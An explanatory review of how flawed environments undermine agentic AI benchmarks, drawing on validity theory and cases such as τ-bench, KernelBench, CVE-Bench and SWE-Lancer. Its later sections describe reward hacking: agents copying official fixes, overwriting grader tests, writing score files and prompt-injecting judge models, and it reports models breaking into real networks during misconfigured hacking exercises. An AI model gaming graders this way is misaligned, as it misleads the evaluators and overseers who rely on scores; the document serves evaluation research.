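# Construct validity of agentic AI evaluations when the test environment is flawed

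## What is an agentic evaluation, and how can its environment misbehave?

An agentic evaluation is a test in which an AI system has to take actions as well as answer questions. The system works with files, websites, databases or a simulated computer network, and its score depends on what it gets done there. Developers use these tests to compare models, and some developers and governments also use them to judge whether a model has become dangerous. The scores can be misleading. For example, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the fifty airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark (a published set of test tasks with a scoring rule) for customer-service agents.

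The company Sierra built τ-bench. In each task, a language model plays a customer who wants, for instance, to change a flight. The agent talks with this customer, must follow a written policy, and can look up and change records in a database. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the agent succeeds if and only if the database ends up matching the expected outcome. But *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as when the customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket and a good agent refuses. Refusing leaves the database unchanged, but so does returning an empty response. A trivial agent that returned only empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. The trivial agent would also pass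 6% of the benchmark's retail tasks.

Several later models also fell below that mark. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists results for fourteen models on fifty airline tasks, all in the same set-up. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 30%, and o3 scored 20%. An agent that tries to complete a task can make one forbidden change to a booking and fail where an empty reply would have passed, so GPT-5's low score does not mean that it serves airline customers worse than an empty reply would. It also does not mean that every score on the benchmark is 38 points too high. An agent that read the policy and refused for the right reason deserved its pass, but the score does not distinguish that pass from one given to an empty reply.

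### From the task to the score

Suppose that, in such a test, an AI agent must fix a bug in a calendar program. The bug makes an event that repeats every month on the 31st vanish in the shorter months.

The *task* is a single test with defined inputs and a criterion of success. The inputs here are a copy of the program's code and a bug report. The criterion is that the program moves the event to the last day of a shorter month, as requested in the bug report, and still does everything else it did before.

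The *model* is the language model under test. It takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a file on its own. The *scaffold* adds prompts that tell the model how to work, tools such as a file editor and a command line, and a control loop that runs each tool call the model writes and returns the result to it. The model and scaffold together make up the *agent*. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that can plan and act towards goals in complex surroundings with limited human input.

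The agent works in an *environment*, which is everything it can observe or change during the task. For the calendar job, that means the code, its version history, the tests its programmers wrote, the installed software, and the network if there is a connection. On τ-bench, the environment also includes the simulated customer. The agent reads the report, searches for the lines that compute repeat dates, writes a short script that reproduces the bug, and changes three lines. It runs the existing tests, gets an error about February, changes the lines again, and submits.

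The *harness* is the infrastructure that hosts the environment, runs the agent in it, stops the run at a time or cost limit, and calls the grader. It also keeps the *log*, the full record of the run, which contains the instructions, reasoning, actions, tool results, submission and grading. A log is also called a trace, transcript or trajectory. The term "harness" is not used consistently either. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls the scaffold an "agent harness", so a published remark about "the harness" may refer to the scaffold or to the infrastructure around it.

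The *grader* turns the agent's result into a score. For the calendar job, it consists of a few new tests, which the buggy program failed, and the old tests, which it passed. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, works this way. Other benchmarks use a person or a second language model as the grader, often because the result is a conversation or a long piece of writing.

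The calendar job ends in a pass or a fail, and a benchmark's *score* is usually the share of tasks passed. The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another, so evaluators repeat the attempts, and the score then depends a good deal on how they count the passes. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each attempt will pass all of three attempts about 42% of the time, and at least one of the three about 98% of the time.

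The score depends on all these parts, though people mostly read it as a fact about the model. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) write it as S(m, c, j), the reward that model m receives under scaffold c from scorer j. A leaderboard holds c and j fixed and lists the score as m's. When Zhang and colleagues ran τ-bench with each of its own four scaffolds, the same model's reward varied by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ranking of models changed.

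Their second, more extreme case is ComtradeBench, a benchmark for collecting trade records from a faulty data service. Its original scaffold retried failed requests, moved through the pages, removed duplicates and submitted the records. Two leading models scored 97.5 in this setup, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a score supports a claim about a model only if the scaffold lets the model make the decisions the benchmark is supposed to measure. Otherwise, the score should be reported as the performance of the whole system.

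### Comparing models and looking for danger

Evaluators use scores like these in two ways. A *capability benchmark* compares models. For example, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* runs the same models under several scaffolds (though only one for the airline tasks above), so that a buyer or researcher can see which combination does best. If its scores are inaccurate, someone picks the wrong model or misjudges the pace of progress.

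A *dangerous-capability test* asks whether a model could do or enable severe harm, for example by carrying out a cyberattack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach. Evaluators choose tasks that represent the capabilities a criminal would need. They define a capability threshold, a level at which serious misuse becomes possible, and tie it to a score on those tasks. Typically they use the results to argue that the model lacks the capability and that no special safeguards are necessary. This argument depends on a low score, so a score that is low only because something in the environment broke would give false reassurance.

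The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of this kind on December 1, 2026. Its environment, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether a model can discover and exploit a way into a company network on its own when nobody has planted one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, as evaluators commonly do to find out what the underlying model can do, including what the public version would refuse.

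Whether a cyber range is a dangerous-capability test depends on the claim someone wants to support with the score. A security firm could use the same network to rank hacking agents.

### Why agents are harder to test than question-answering models

Traditional tests for language models are much simpler than agentic evaluations. In MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the model reads a question and picks an option, and a program checks the choice against an answer key. Such tests also have faults, such as including questions the model may have seen during training, but the model can do nothing during the exam except answer.

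An agent with a command line can do much besides the assigned task. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) define the test to include everything the agent can inspect, call or change, the feedback it receives, and the procedure that scores its behaviour. They describe how benchmarks became more realistic, moving from fixed data sets to scripted emulators, then to sandboxes with tools, then to containers that reproduce an entire code repository, and recently to live tests whose tasks and feedback change over time. Each step made the test more like real work but also gave the agent new ways to raise its score. In a container, the agent may find files meant for the grader, and if it gets live feedback often enough, it can use that to work out the answer.

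The calendar job has such openings. The record of past versions may contain the developers' actual fix for the bug, and the agent can rewrite the grader's test files if they are within its reach. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), a study of how agents can game benchmarks, puts *isolation failure* first in its list of flaws. In an isolation failure, the agent and evaluator share an environment or even a single running process. The problem is worse in tests of hacking skill, because an agent that is good at finding weaknesses in software can also find them in the test software. Breaking the environment may be easier than solving the task, a paradox central to the argument of *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026).

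Success is also harder to check than on a multiple-choice question, which has one right answer. The calendar bug has many correct repairs, and a handful of tests has to distinguish them from the wrong ones. The tests may accept a repair that works in April but fails in leap years, or reject a good one that takes an unexpected form. Both kinds of error occur in practice. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang's plain-language companion to the study by Zhu and colleagues, cites an agent that had to calculate the duration of a route on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. The agent answered "45 + 8 minutes" and got credit, though the right answer was 63 minutes. Anthropic reports an opposite case, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, and failed the task as written.

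Finally, a pass or fail result records almost nothing about how the agent reached it, which is Kirgis and colleagues' main complaint about current practice. Suppose that three agents attempt the calendar job. The first traces the fault and repairs it, the second copies the repair from the version history, and the third understands the fault but cannot save its change because the file editor crashes. The first two pass and the third fails. Yet the first and third agents have similar capability, and we have learned very little about the second's. Someone could see these differences by reading the log, if the harness kept it.

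### Three forms of misbehaviour

An environment misbehaves when it gives away the answer or the credit, blocks an agent that has the capability being tested, or differs from how the agent or the evaluator understands it. This can happen without any bad intent from the agent, as with the empty agent on τ-bench. A flaw may also leave some runs unaffected. Shao and colleagues note that an exposed answer file does not harm the measurement if the agent never uses it.

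*TreasuryQA Bench* (October 2026) is a simple case of an environment giving away answers. It tests whether agents can find and read the right page in an archive of scanned financial records, using 70 questions with numerical answers. But the agents' command lines could also reach the web, and in 13 passing attempts the agent took its figures from another copy of a volume, a statute or the benchmark's own materials. *TreasuryQA Bench* counts these attempts as failures. It lets stand four passes by Grok in which the figures appear in no tool output, because the grader checks only the number. An agent can also get credit when there is no answer to find, as the silent agent does on τ-bench. Zhu and colleagues class that flaw as a failure of task validity (an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target capability), as distinct from outcome validity (the grader reports success if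 and only if the agent solved the task).

Blocking has the opposite effect. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. By 2025, the sites behind 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section had changed their layout, addresses or functions. The grader still looked for page elements that no longer existed, so it marked correct work as failed. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one leading agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points.

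The mismatch between an environment and its description drew wide attention in the summer of 2026. Claude models had been doing hacking exercises under a prompt that described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner running the tests, knew about the error. The models got into the systems of three real organisations, at first believing that these systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened. A later, larger search brought the count to four, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the same kind of error in Irregular's tests of OpenAI models.

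A mismatch can raise or lower a score. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error on Zero Energy gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, which if anything made the network easier to break than its designers intended. In a different AISI exercise, a faulty prompt led agents in some runs to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI's *Incident Report* says that this sometimes made an already hard task harder.

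An environment can also have several faults at once. An agent that does nothing scores 38% on the fifty airline tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues found that 25 of those same tasks contain errors or ambiguities that can make a competent agent fail. A reader cannot tell from the score alone which faults affected it, or whether it is too high or too low.

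## What does validity theory require of a test score?

A score on a faulty benchmark may be too high, too low, or right by accident. To find out which, an evaluator has to state what the score is supposed to mean and what must be true for it to mean that. Psychologists and educators have studied this problem as validity theory for about seventy years. The joint *Standards* for testing, published by three American professional associations, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a given use, as Shepard (2016) notes in *Evaluating test validity*. Under this definition, an evaluator can't say whether τ-bench is valid without first specifying how its scores will be interpreted and used.

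### Attributes with no single criterion

In the early 1950s, testers commonly checked a test against a criterion, an independent measure of whatever they wanted to predict. An employer who has applicants arrange blocks, for example, wants to know whether those with higher scores later do better work. Testers could also check a test's content, by defining the subject and sampling questions from it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed attributes such as anxiety, for which neither method is fully adequate, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. An anxiety test could be checked against a psychiatrist's ratings, but those ratings are also fallible, and any better standard used to check them would need its own justification. Cronbach and Meehl called such an attribute a *construct*, and the support for interpreting a score as a measure of it *construct validity*.

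Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. But if someone offers X as a measure of proneness to anxiety, other interpretations are possible, such as that it measures academic ambition. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of a student's tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or career aims, as a measure of ambition should. Together, these findings support the anxiety interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl called the theory behind such a pattern a *nomological network*, a set of lawlike relations that connect constructs with one another and with observable things.

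A test can even become more trusted than the criterion that first justified it. The mercury thermometer was first used as a stand-in for the feeling of heat. It gave more regular results than touch, physicists worked out why, and nobody now rejects a reading because the room feels warmer.

The ability to repair software has no perfect criterion either. Hidden tests and the programmers who review repairs both accept some bad ones. If the tests accept an agent's repair and a reviewer rejects it, the fault may lie with the tests, the reviewer, or an idea of "repair" that is too vague to settle the case. Cronbach and Meehl warned that when two measures disagree unexpectedly, the disagreement alone does not show where the fault lies.

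### Validity as a property of what scores mean

The traditional view divided validity into content, criterion and construct types, and let testers offer one in place of another. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, rejected this division and argued that all three kinds of evidence bear on what a score means. He held that validity is a property of that meaning and of the actions people base on it, not of the test itself. One reason is that scores depend on the test-takers and the setting as well as the questions. For example, a score on OSWorld's Chrome tasks no longer meant the same thing once the live websites had changed.

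Messick named two threats to validity. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test leaves out important parts of the construct. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, scores differ between test-takers for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick called this effect *construct-irrelevant difficulty* when it makes a test harder. For example, a history exam may demand so much reading that pupils who know the history but read poorly get low scores. He called it *construct-irrelevant easiness* when it makes a test easier, for example because a musician has already practised the piece set for a sight-reading exam. For a software agent, a file editor that crashes creates irrelevant difficulty, and a copy of the official fix in the version history creates irrelevant easiness.

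Messick describes construct-irrelevant variance as *reliable* variance. A poor reader does badly on a wordy history exam every time, and an agent that has learned to look for the official fix will find it on most attempts. Repeating the test therefore does not average the error away, and consistent scores are not evidence that the environment is sound.

Whether a source of variance is irrelevant depends on the construct, so an evaluator cannot tell which features of an environment are flaws without first defining the construct. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but Messick points out that American mathematics teachers counted it as part of a broader construct, "mathematical power". ComtradeBench is meant to measure how well an agent copes with a faulty data service, but the same faults in a code-repair benchmark would be construct-irrelevant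 difficulty.

Messick treated validity as a single judgement but distinguished six aspects of it so that testers would not overlook any of the evidence. The agentic examples in the table are illustrative.

| Aspect | Evidence needed | Example from agent testing |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The tasks are relevant to the construct and represent all its important parts | A repair benchmark with only Python projects leaves out faults in other languages |
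| Substantive | Test-takers actually use the processes that the tasks are meant to call on | The log shows the agent tracing the fault, with no sign of a copied fix |
| Structural | The scoring rule matches the structure of the construct | A repair that breaks an old feature fails, however many new tests it passes |
| Generalizability | Scores hold across tasks, occasions and settings | The pass rate stays about the same on fresh tasks and repeated attempts |
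| External | Scores relate to other measures as theory predicts | Agents with higher scores also write more patches that maintainers accept |
| Consequential | Any harm from using the scores does not stem from a flaw in the test | No developer drops a safeguard because a broken tool lowered a hacking score |

The consequential aspect remains disputed. Cizek's *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* treats the meaning of scores and their use as incompatible concerns. The substantive aspect is the most revealing when the environment is flawed. Messick wanted testers to collect evidence that test-takers engage in the intended processes, for example by having them think aloud, and not just expert opinion that the tasks look right. The silent agent on τ-bench passed tasks that an expert could have approved, but it did none of the reading, checking or refusing they were written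 to elicit.

### From a pass rate to a decision

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) proposes organising validation as an argument, which gives evaluators a starting point that the six aspects, though a useful checklist, do not. The evaluator first writes out the *interpretation/use argument*, which contains every inference that leads from the observed performance to the claim and its use, along with the assumptions behind each inference. In the *validity argument*, the evaluator then judges whether this chain is coherent and complete and whether its assumptions are plausible, with more ambitious claims needing more support.

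The chain usually has four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on Kane's approach, notes that any of them might be unjustified. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks like the calendar job in the previous section, and a company wants to conclude that the agent can repair real software faults.

*Scoring* is the step from what the agent did to a recorded pass or fail. It assumes outcome validity, which here means that the grader passes every real repair and nothing else. This assumption fails if the agent can overwrite the grader's test files, or if the tests ignore leap years. The total score can hide such errors. If the grader accepts ten bad repairs and rejects ten good ones, the score of 60 matches the number of faults the agent repaired, even though 20 tasks are graded wrongly. If an evaluator then fixed only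 the tests that accept bad repairs, the score would fall to 50, ten below the correct total.

*Generalization* is the inference from the score on these 100 tasks to the expected score across all the tasks the benchmark could reasonably have included, which Kane calls the universe of generalization (*Reflections on a framework for validation five years on*, 2015). If the tasks are a random sample and their results are independent, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A faulty environment can make the results dependent. If 30 tasks come from one project, and that project's container lacks a library they need, all 30 fail together and the true margin is wider. But a flaw that affects every task may leave the inference intact, because an agent that finds the official fix in each of 100 containers will probably find it in the next 100.

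The copied fix undermines *extrapolation*, the inference from performance on the test to performance at work. Extrapolation assumes that whatever made the agent succeed or fail in the test will also be present on the job, but a bug that a customer reported this morning has no official fix in the version history. A stricter grader would not help, because the copied code works and the grader was correct to accept it. The evaluator has to remove the fix from the environment. A crashing editor breaks the same assumption if programmers at the company have one that works, but it makes the test understate the agent's ability instead of overstating it.

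A *decision* based on a score needs its own assumptions. Suppose the company lets agents that score at least 55% merge repairs without human review, and it chose this cut-off by studying agents that could copy the official fixes. Without access to the fixes, an equally capable agent might score 45% and miss the cut-off. Kane separates claims from uses for this reason. The claim that the agent can repair faults may be true even if the company's rule is unjustified.

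Messick doubted that evaluators would write down all the right assumptions. Kane had earlier illustrated his approach with a test that placed students in either remedial algebra or calculus, and had examined seven assumptions. Messick observed that none of them explicitly addressed the scoring structure. The test added up marks, so students could make up for weakness in some algebra skills with strength in others, and nobody had asked whether that was acceptable. Agent evaluations have the same problem. For example, the 2026 hacking exercises relied on an unlisted assumption that they were offline, and the evaluators did not know that this assumption had failed.

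### Measurement plus assumptions

The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) adapted Kane's approach to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They write the structure of a benchmark claim as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the inference someone wants to draw. The scores alone do not imply I, so an evaluator has to find out whether A holds. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend four steps:

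1. Define the intended inference, including the construct and how far the claim reaches.
2. State the conditions under which each part of the inference would be valid.
3. Gather evidence for and against those conditions.
4. Constrain the inference to what the evidence supports, and then go through the steps again.

Their simplest case is the standard inference in machine learning, from a model's error on test data to its error on new data of the same kind. The measured error is

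R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the model, xᵢ is one of n test inputs, yᵢ is its correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between the model's answer and the correct one. The quantity of interest is R(f), the average penalty the model would receive over an unlimited supply of new cases. R̂(f) is a good estimate of R(f) if the test data are independent of the model, if the cases are independent draws from one distribution, and if there are enough of them.

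Freiesleben and Zezulka had in mind models that predict labels for fixed data, and an agent can violate their conditions in additional ways. With an ordinary model, independence usually fails before the test, because developers trained or tuned the model on the test data. An agent can also break independence during the test by downloading the answers. It can also edit the grader's files, which changes ℓ, although the formula treats ℓ as fixed.

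Freiesleben and Zezulka's main worked example is ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Researchers took falling error rates on ImageNet as a sign of progress in image classification generally. When another team rebuilt the test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking remained the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude that ImageNet gives poor support to claims about absolute error rates elsewhere, but much better support to claims about which model is better.

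Agent evaluators need separate evidence that their rankings are equally robust. A ranking is stable only if changes in the test affect the models in roughly the same way, but a shortcut helps only the agents that find and use it. Zhang and colleagues found that even changing the scaffold reordered the models on τ-bench.

A second case concerns low scores. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, using survey data on more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Some concluded that such outcomes are inherently unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that conclusion requires further conditions, including enough data, sufficiently varied models, and measurements of the relevant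 features. Similarly, before concluding that agents lack a capability because none solved a task, an evaluator must rule out that the task was unsolvable, the tools were broken, or the attempts were too few.

### Validity as causation

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) instead defined a test as a valid measure of an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Validity is then a fact about the test, whether or not anyone has argued for it. Supporters of this view can object that Kane's approach is too permissive because it covers any interpretation of a score and any kind of evidence for it, and so neglects measurement.

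An evaluator who follows Kane would start with the company's claim about repairing real faults, list the assumptions behind it, examine the weakest one, and narrow the claim if necessary. The narrowed claim might be "this agent repairs about half of the well-described faults in Python projects when it has a working editor".

The causal account requires experiments. The evaluator could run the same agent twice, once with the official fixes in the version history and once without them. If removing the fixes lowered the score from 60% to 45%, access to them would have caused part of the original score. The evaluator could then hold the environment constant and compare agents known from other evidence to differ in repair skill. If their scores did not differ, the test would fail as a measure of that skill, however realistic its tasks looked.

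The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same benchmark. Suppose a benchmark is full of shortcuts, but its scores still predict which agents' patches maintainers will accept, perhaps because agents that program well are also good at finding shortcuts. Under Kane's approach, a company could use the scores for that prediction if the evidence supported it. On the causal account, the benchmark would not be a valid measure of repair skill to the extent that shortcuts rather than skill produced the differences in scores. This objection matters in practice because the prediction could fail once someone closed the shortcuts or a developer trained a model to look for them.

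The causal account has its own difficulty, because it requires the attribute to exist. "Ability to repair software" may be one attribute, or it may be a loose name for reading code, guessing what users want, and running tests patiently. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as complementary: the causal account describes what validity is, and the argument-based account describes how people can learn about it. That seems right for faulty environments, because a written argument identifies the assumption that an exposed fix would break, and an experiment can show whether it did.

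### Does a theory built for people apply to AI systems?

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as a "postulated attribute of people", and an AI agent is not a person. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) warns that a test that measures a construct well in humans may fail outside the population it was designed for. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing of language models, notes that psychometrics assumes fairly stable traits, but a model's behaviour can change with the wording of a prompt or the settings used to generate text. It adds that a construct such as personality may not mean the same thing for a model as for a human.

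These objections are strongest against borrowed instruments, such as a personality questionnaire given to a chatbot. An evaluator can use Messick's or Kane's reasoning without borrowing a human test. Messick applied his principles to scores for groups, situations, objects and institutions as well as people, including the quality of artworks and school dropout rates. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case. Social scientists have long measured abstract and contested concepts, such as democracy and media bias, that are not traits of individual minds.

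Wallach and colleagues distinguish four levels: a broad background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements. For the repair agent, the background concept might be "can fix software". An explicit definition might be "given a bug report and the code as it stood that day, produces a change that removes the fault and preserves all other behaviour". The tasks, harness and grader are the instruments, and 60% is the measurement. Because the definition specifies the code "as it stood that day", the environment should not contain later versions. Separating the levels lets people debate whether to exclude those versions before they debate the grader.

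The problem of stability can also be partly solved. If changing the scaffold changes the score, the evaluator can limit the claim to one model in one scaffold and test how far it extends to others. This claim is less general, but it does not require the agent's traits to stay the same across scaffolds.

The rest of the objection concerns background knowledge. An employer who sees a person fix a difficult bug can infer much else about that person, because people know from long experience which human abilities go together. Nobody can assume that the same abilities go together in an AI agent. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI research has no explicit nomological network for its constructs. Cronbach and Meehl could reject the interpretation of test X as a measure of ambition because they had some idea of what ambition correlates with. An evaluator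 who wants to know whether a score reflects "autonomous hacking ability" has much less theory to draw on, and depends more on logs and on experiments with the environment. The logic of validation therefore still applies to AI, but evaluators lack much of the knowledge that makes it easy to apply to people.

### What benchmark builders do

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how closely builders of language-model benchmarks follow this theory. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and an initial screening with a language model reduced these to 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring, and the claims its builders made.

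Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were for concepts that are contested or have no clear definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% used only tasks taken from easily obtained data. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others that measure similar phenomena. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) has since looked for this last kind of evidence across 56 benchmarks.

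Of the papers, 53.4% presented some evidence for construct validity. Bean and colleagues set a low bar, counting even papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also somewhat rough, because reviewers agreed only moderately when they coded 46 of the papers a second time (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Still, the review gives no reason to think that builders routinely make the kind of argument Kane describes.

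Bean and colleagues offer eight recommendations, which include defining the phenomenon, controlling for unrelated skills, checking whether models saw the tasks in training, and analysing errors. These are sensible, but they mostly suit tests with fixed questions. None of them covers keeping the agent away from the grader or checking that the environment matches its description. The recommended error analysis looks at cases where models fail, so it could uncover a crashing editor but would miss every pass that an agent got through a shortcut. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at the conferences, and it ends in 2024, so it is weak evidence about current agent testing.

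Salaudeen and colleagues examine the claims people make using existing benchmarks. They ask whether a claim is about something directly measurable, which they call a criterion, or about a construct, and how far it goes beyond what the benchmark measured. Their main example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score could support the claim that a model answers such questions well, that it answers specialised scientific questions in general, or that it has general reasoning ability. Each claim requires more evidence than the one before it. A benchmark that fails to support the broadest claim may still support a narrower one.

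Salaudeen and colleagues also show a developer presenting SWE-bench as a proxy for agentic coding and τ-bench as a proxy for tool use. For agent benchmarks like these, their framework needs an added requirement that the evaluator verify the scoring, even for the most modest claim. When a claim concerns exactly what the benchmark measured, they regard construct validity as trivially satisfied and concentrate on whether the tasks cover the subject and whether the result holds in other settings. That works for multiple-choice accuracy if the answer key is right. But "this agent repaired 60% of the faults in the benchmark" is also a narrow claim that looks directly measurable, and it is false if the agent rewrote the grader's tests.

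Researchers have begun to use the framework beyond ordinary benchmarks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies it to studies of whether AI systems could escape human control. The review keeps construct, content and external validity, but drops criterion validity because no established standard exists for constructs such as situational awareness, a system's knowledge of its own circumstances. Everyday practice has changed less. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), people who evaluate AI have given construct validity limited attention. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collects 730 recommended practices from 52 studies, but its review excludes agent testing because this field has only recently begun to develop its own practices.

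## How do environment flaws let an agent pass without the capability?

An agent can pass a test without the capability in two ways. It can complete the task by a route that does not need the capability, or it can leave the task undone and still satisfy the grader. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, keeps these two failures apart by requiring both task validity and outcome validity:

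capability present ⇔ task solved ⇔ grader reports success

The left-hand equivalence is task validity, and the right-hand one is outcome validity. Each can fail in both directions, as in these examples from the calendar job.

| | Pass that should be a fail | Fail that should be a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity fails | The agent copies the official fix from the version history | The agent understands the bug, but the file editor crashes |
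| Outcome validity fails | The repair breaks in leap years, and the tests never try a leap year | The repair works, but a test demands a function name that the bug report never mentions |

KernelBench shows how the two kinds of false pass differ. Agents write kernels, small fast programs for graphics chips, and the grader compares each kernel's output with a reference on random inputs. Zhu and colleagues single out the function mean(softmax(x)). Softmax turns a list of n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is 1/n whatever x is. A kernel that ignores its input and returns 1/n is mathematically correct, but writing it takes almost no skill. They also single out relu(x − 2), which equals x − 2 when x is above 2 and 0 otherwise. If the grader draws its inputs from between 0 and 1, a kernel that always returns 0 passes, although it would be wrong for x = 3. Testing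 on inputs above 2 would fix the relu task, but the softmax task needs replacing because the trivial kernel is correct on every input.

Which equivalence has failed can depend on how the task is described, so writing down what counts as solving it matters more than which label the failure gets. Zhu and colleagues present the silent agent on τ-bench as a failure of task validity, yet the checks they list against it come from the outcome-validity part of their checklist. The agent solved the task without the capability if the task is to leave the database in the right state, but if the task is to recognise a forbidden request and refuse it, the agent did not solve it and the grader was wrong.

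### The checklist's assessment of ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues started from 17 agentic benchmarks that leading AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won academic awards. They scored ten of these against their checklist, giving a point for each check satisfied. The checklist has ten checks of task validity, such as whether the correct answers are out of the agent's reach; twenty of outcome validity, which apply to different types of grader; and thirteen of reporting. Seven benchmarks fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and all ten on reporting.

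A benchmark fell short if it missed even one check, so these counts show that faults are common but give little indication of how serious they are. MLE-bench, in which agents enter machine-learning competitions, missed one check of task validity because its prompt did not state which versions of Python and PyTorch the agent had. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, missed two. Its tests were in a password-protected archive that the agent could not read but could modify, so an agent could replace the tests and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

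Zhu and colleagues measured how much the faults changed scores on KernelBench, whose grader varied the numbers in its random inputs but never their shape or memory layout. They sampled three kernels for each task in the benchmark's first level, asked the model o3-mini to look for flaws and write a test for each one, and checked those tests by hand. They then ran the tests on a whole collection of kernels produced by another team's AI system and found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points. That figure comes from one collection, and it assumes that a kernel should work on shapes and layouts the original grader never tried. Someone who needs a kernel for only one fixed shape could fairly dispute part of it.

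The same team also re-measured CVE-Bench, which some of them had built to test whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker makes a database pause. The grader counted this attack as successful if the pause command appeared in the database's log, but a query can contain the command without running it. This error inflated measured performance by 32.5 percentage points. In another type, the attacker has to make the application contact a forbidden server. The agents were on the same internal network as that server, so they could contact it directly instead of through the application. The researchers became suspicious because agents passed this attack repeatedly across runs. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers blocked this direct access.

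### Eight kinds of design fault

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, published in May 2026, treats the problem as one of computer security. It reviews known cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a score without doing the intended task, and sorts their causes into eight classes of flaw.

Four of the classes let the agent influence the grading. SWE-bench Verified had an *isolation failure*. It ran the agent's patch and the tests in the same container and restored only the known test files, so a new file in the patch could change how the test program behaved. A grader that *trusts untrusted output* takes its evidence from somewhere the agent can write. FrontierSWE, a set of 17 hard programming tasks, read the final score from a file in a folder that was open to the agent during the run. *Remote code execution* means that the grader runs the agent's text as code, as AgentBench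 did with some answers to its database questions. *Prompt injection* is the equivalent weakness in a language-model judge. WebArena pasted the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it began and ended, so the judge could mistake part of the answer for an instruction.

Benchmark builders can also publish the answers with the test. The public code repository for NetArena, a benchmark of network-management tasks, included 5,000 questions and their answers.

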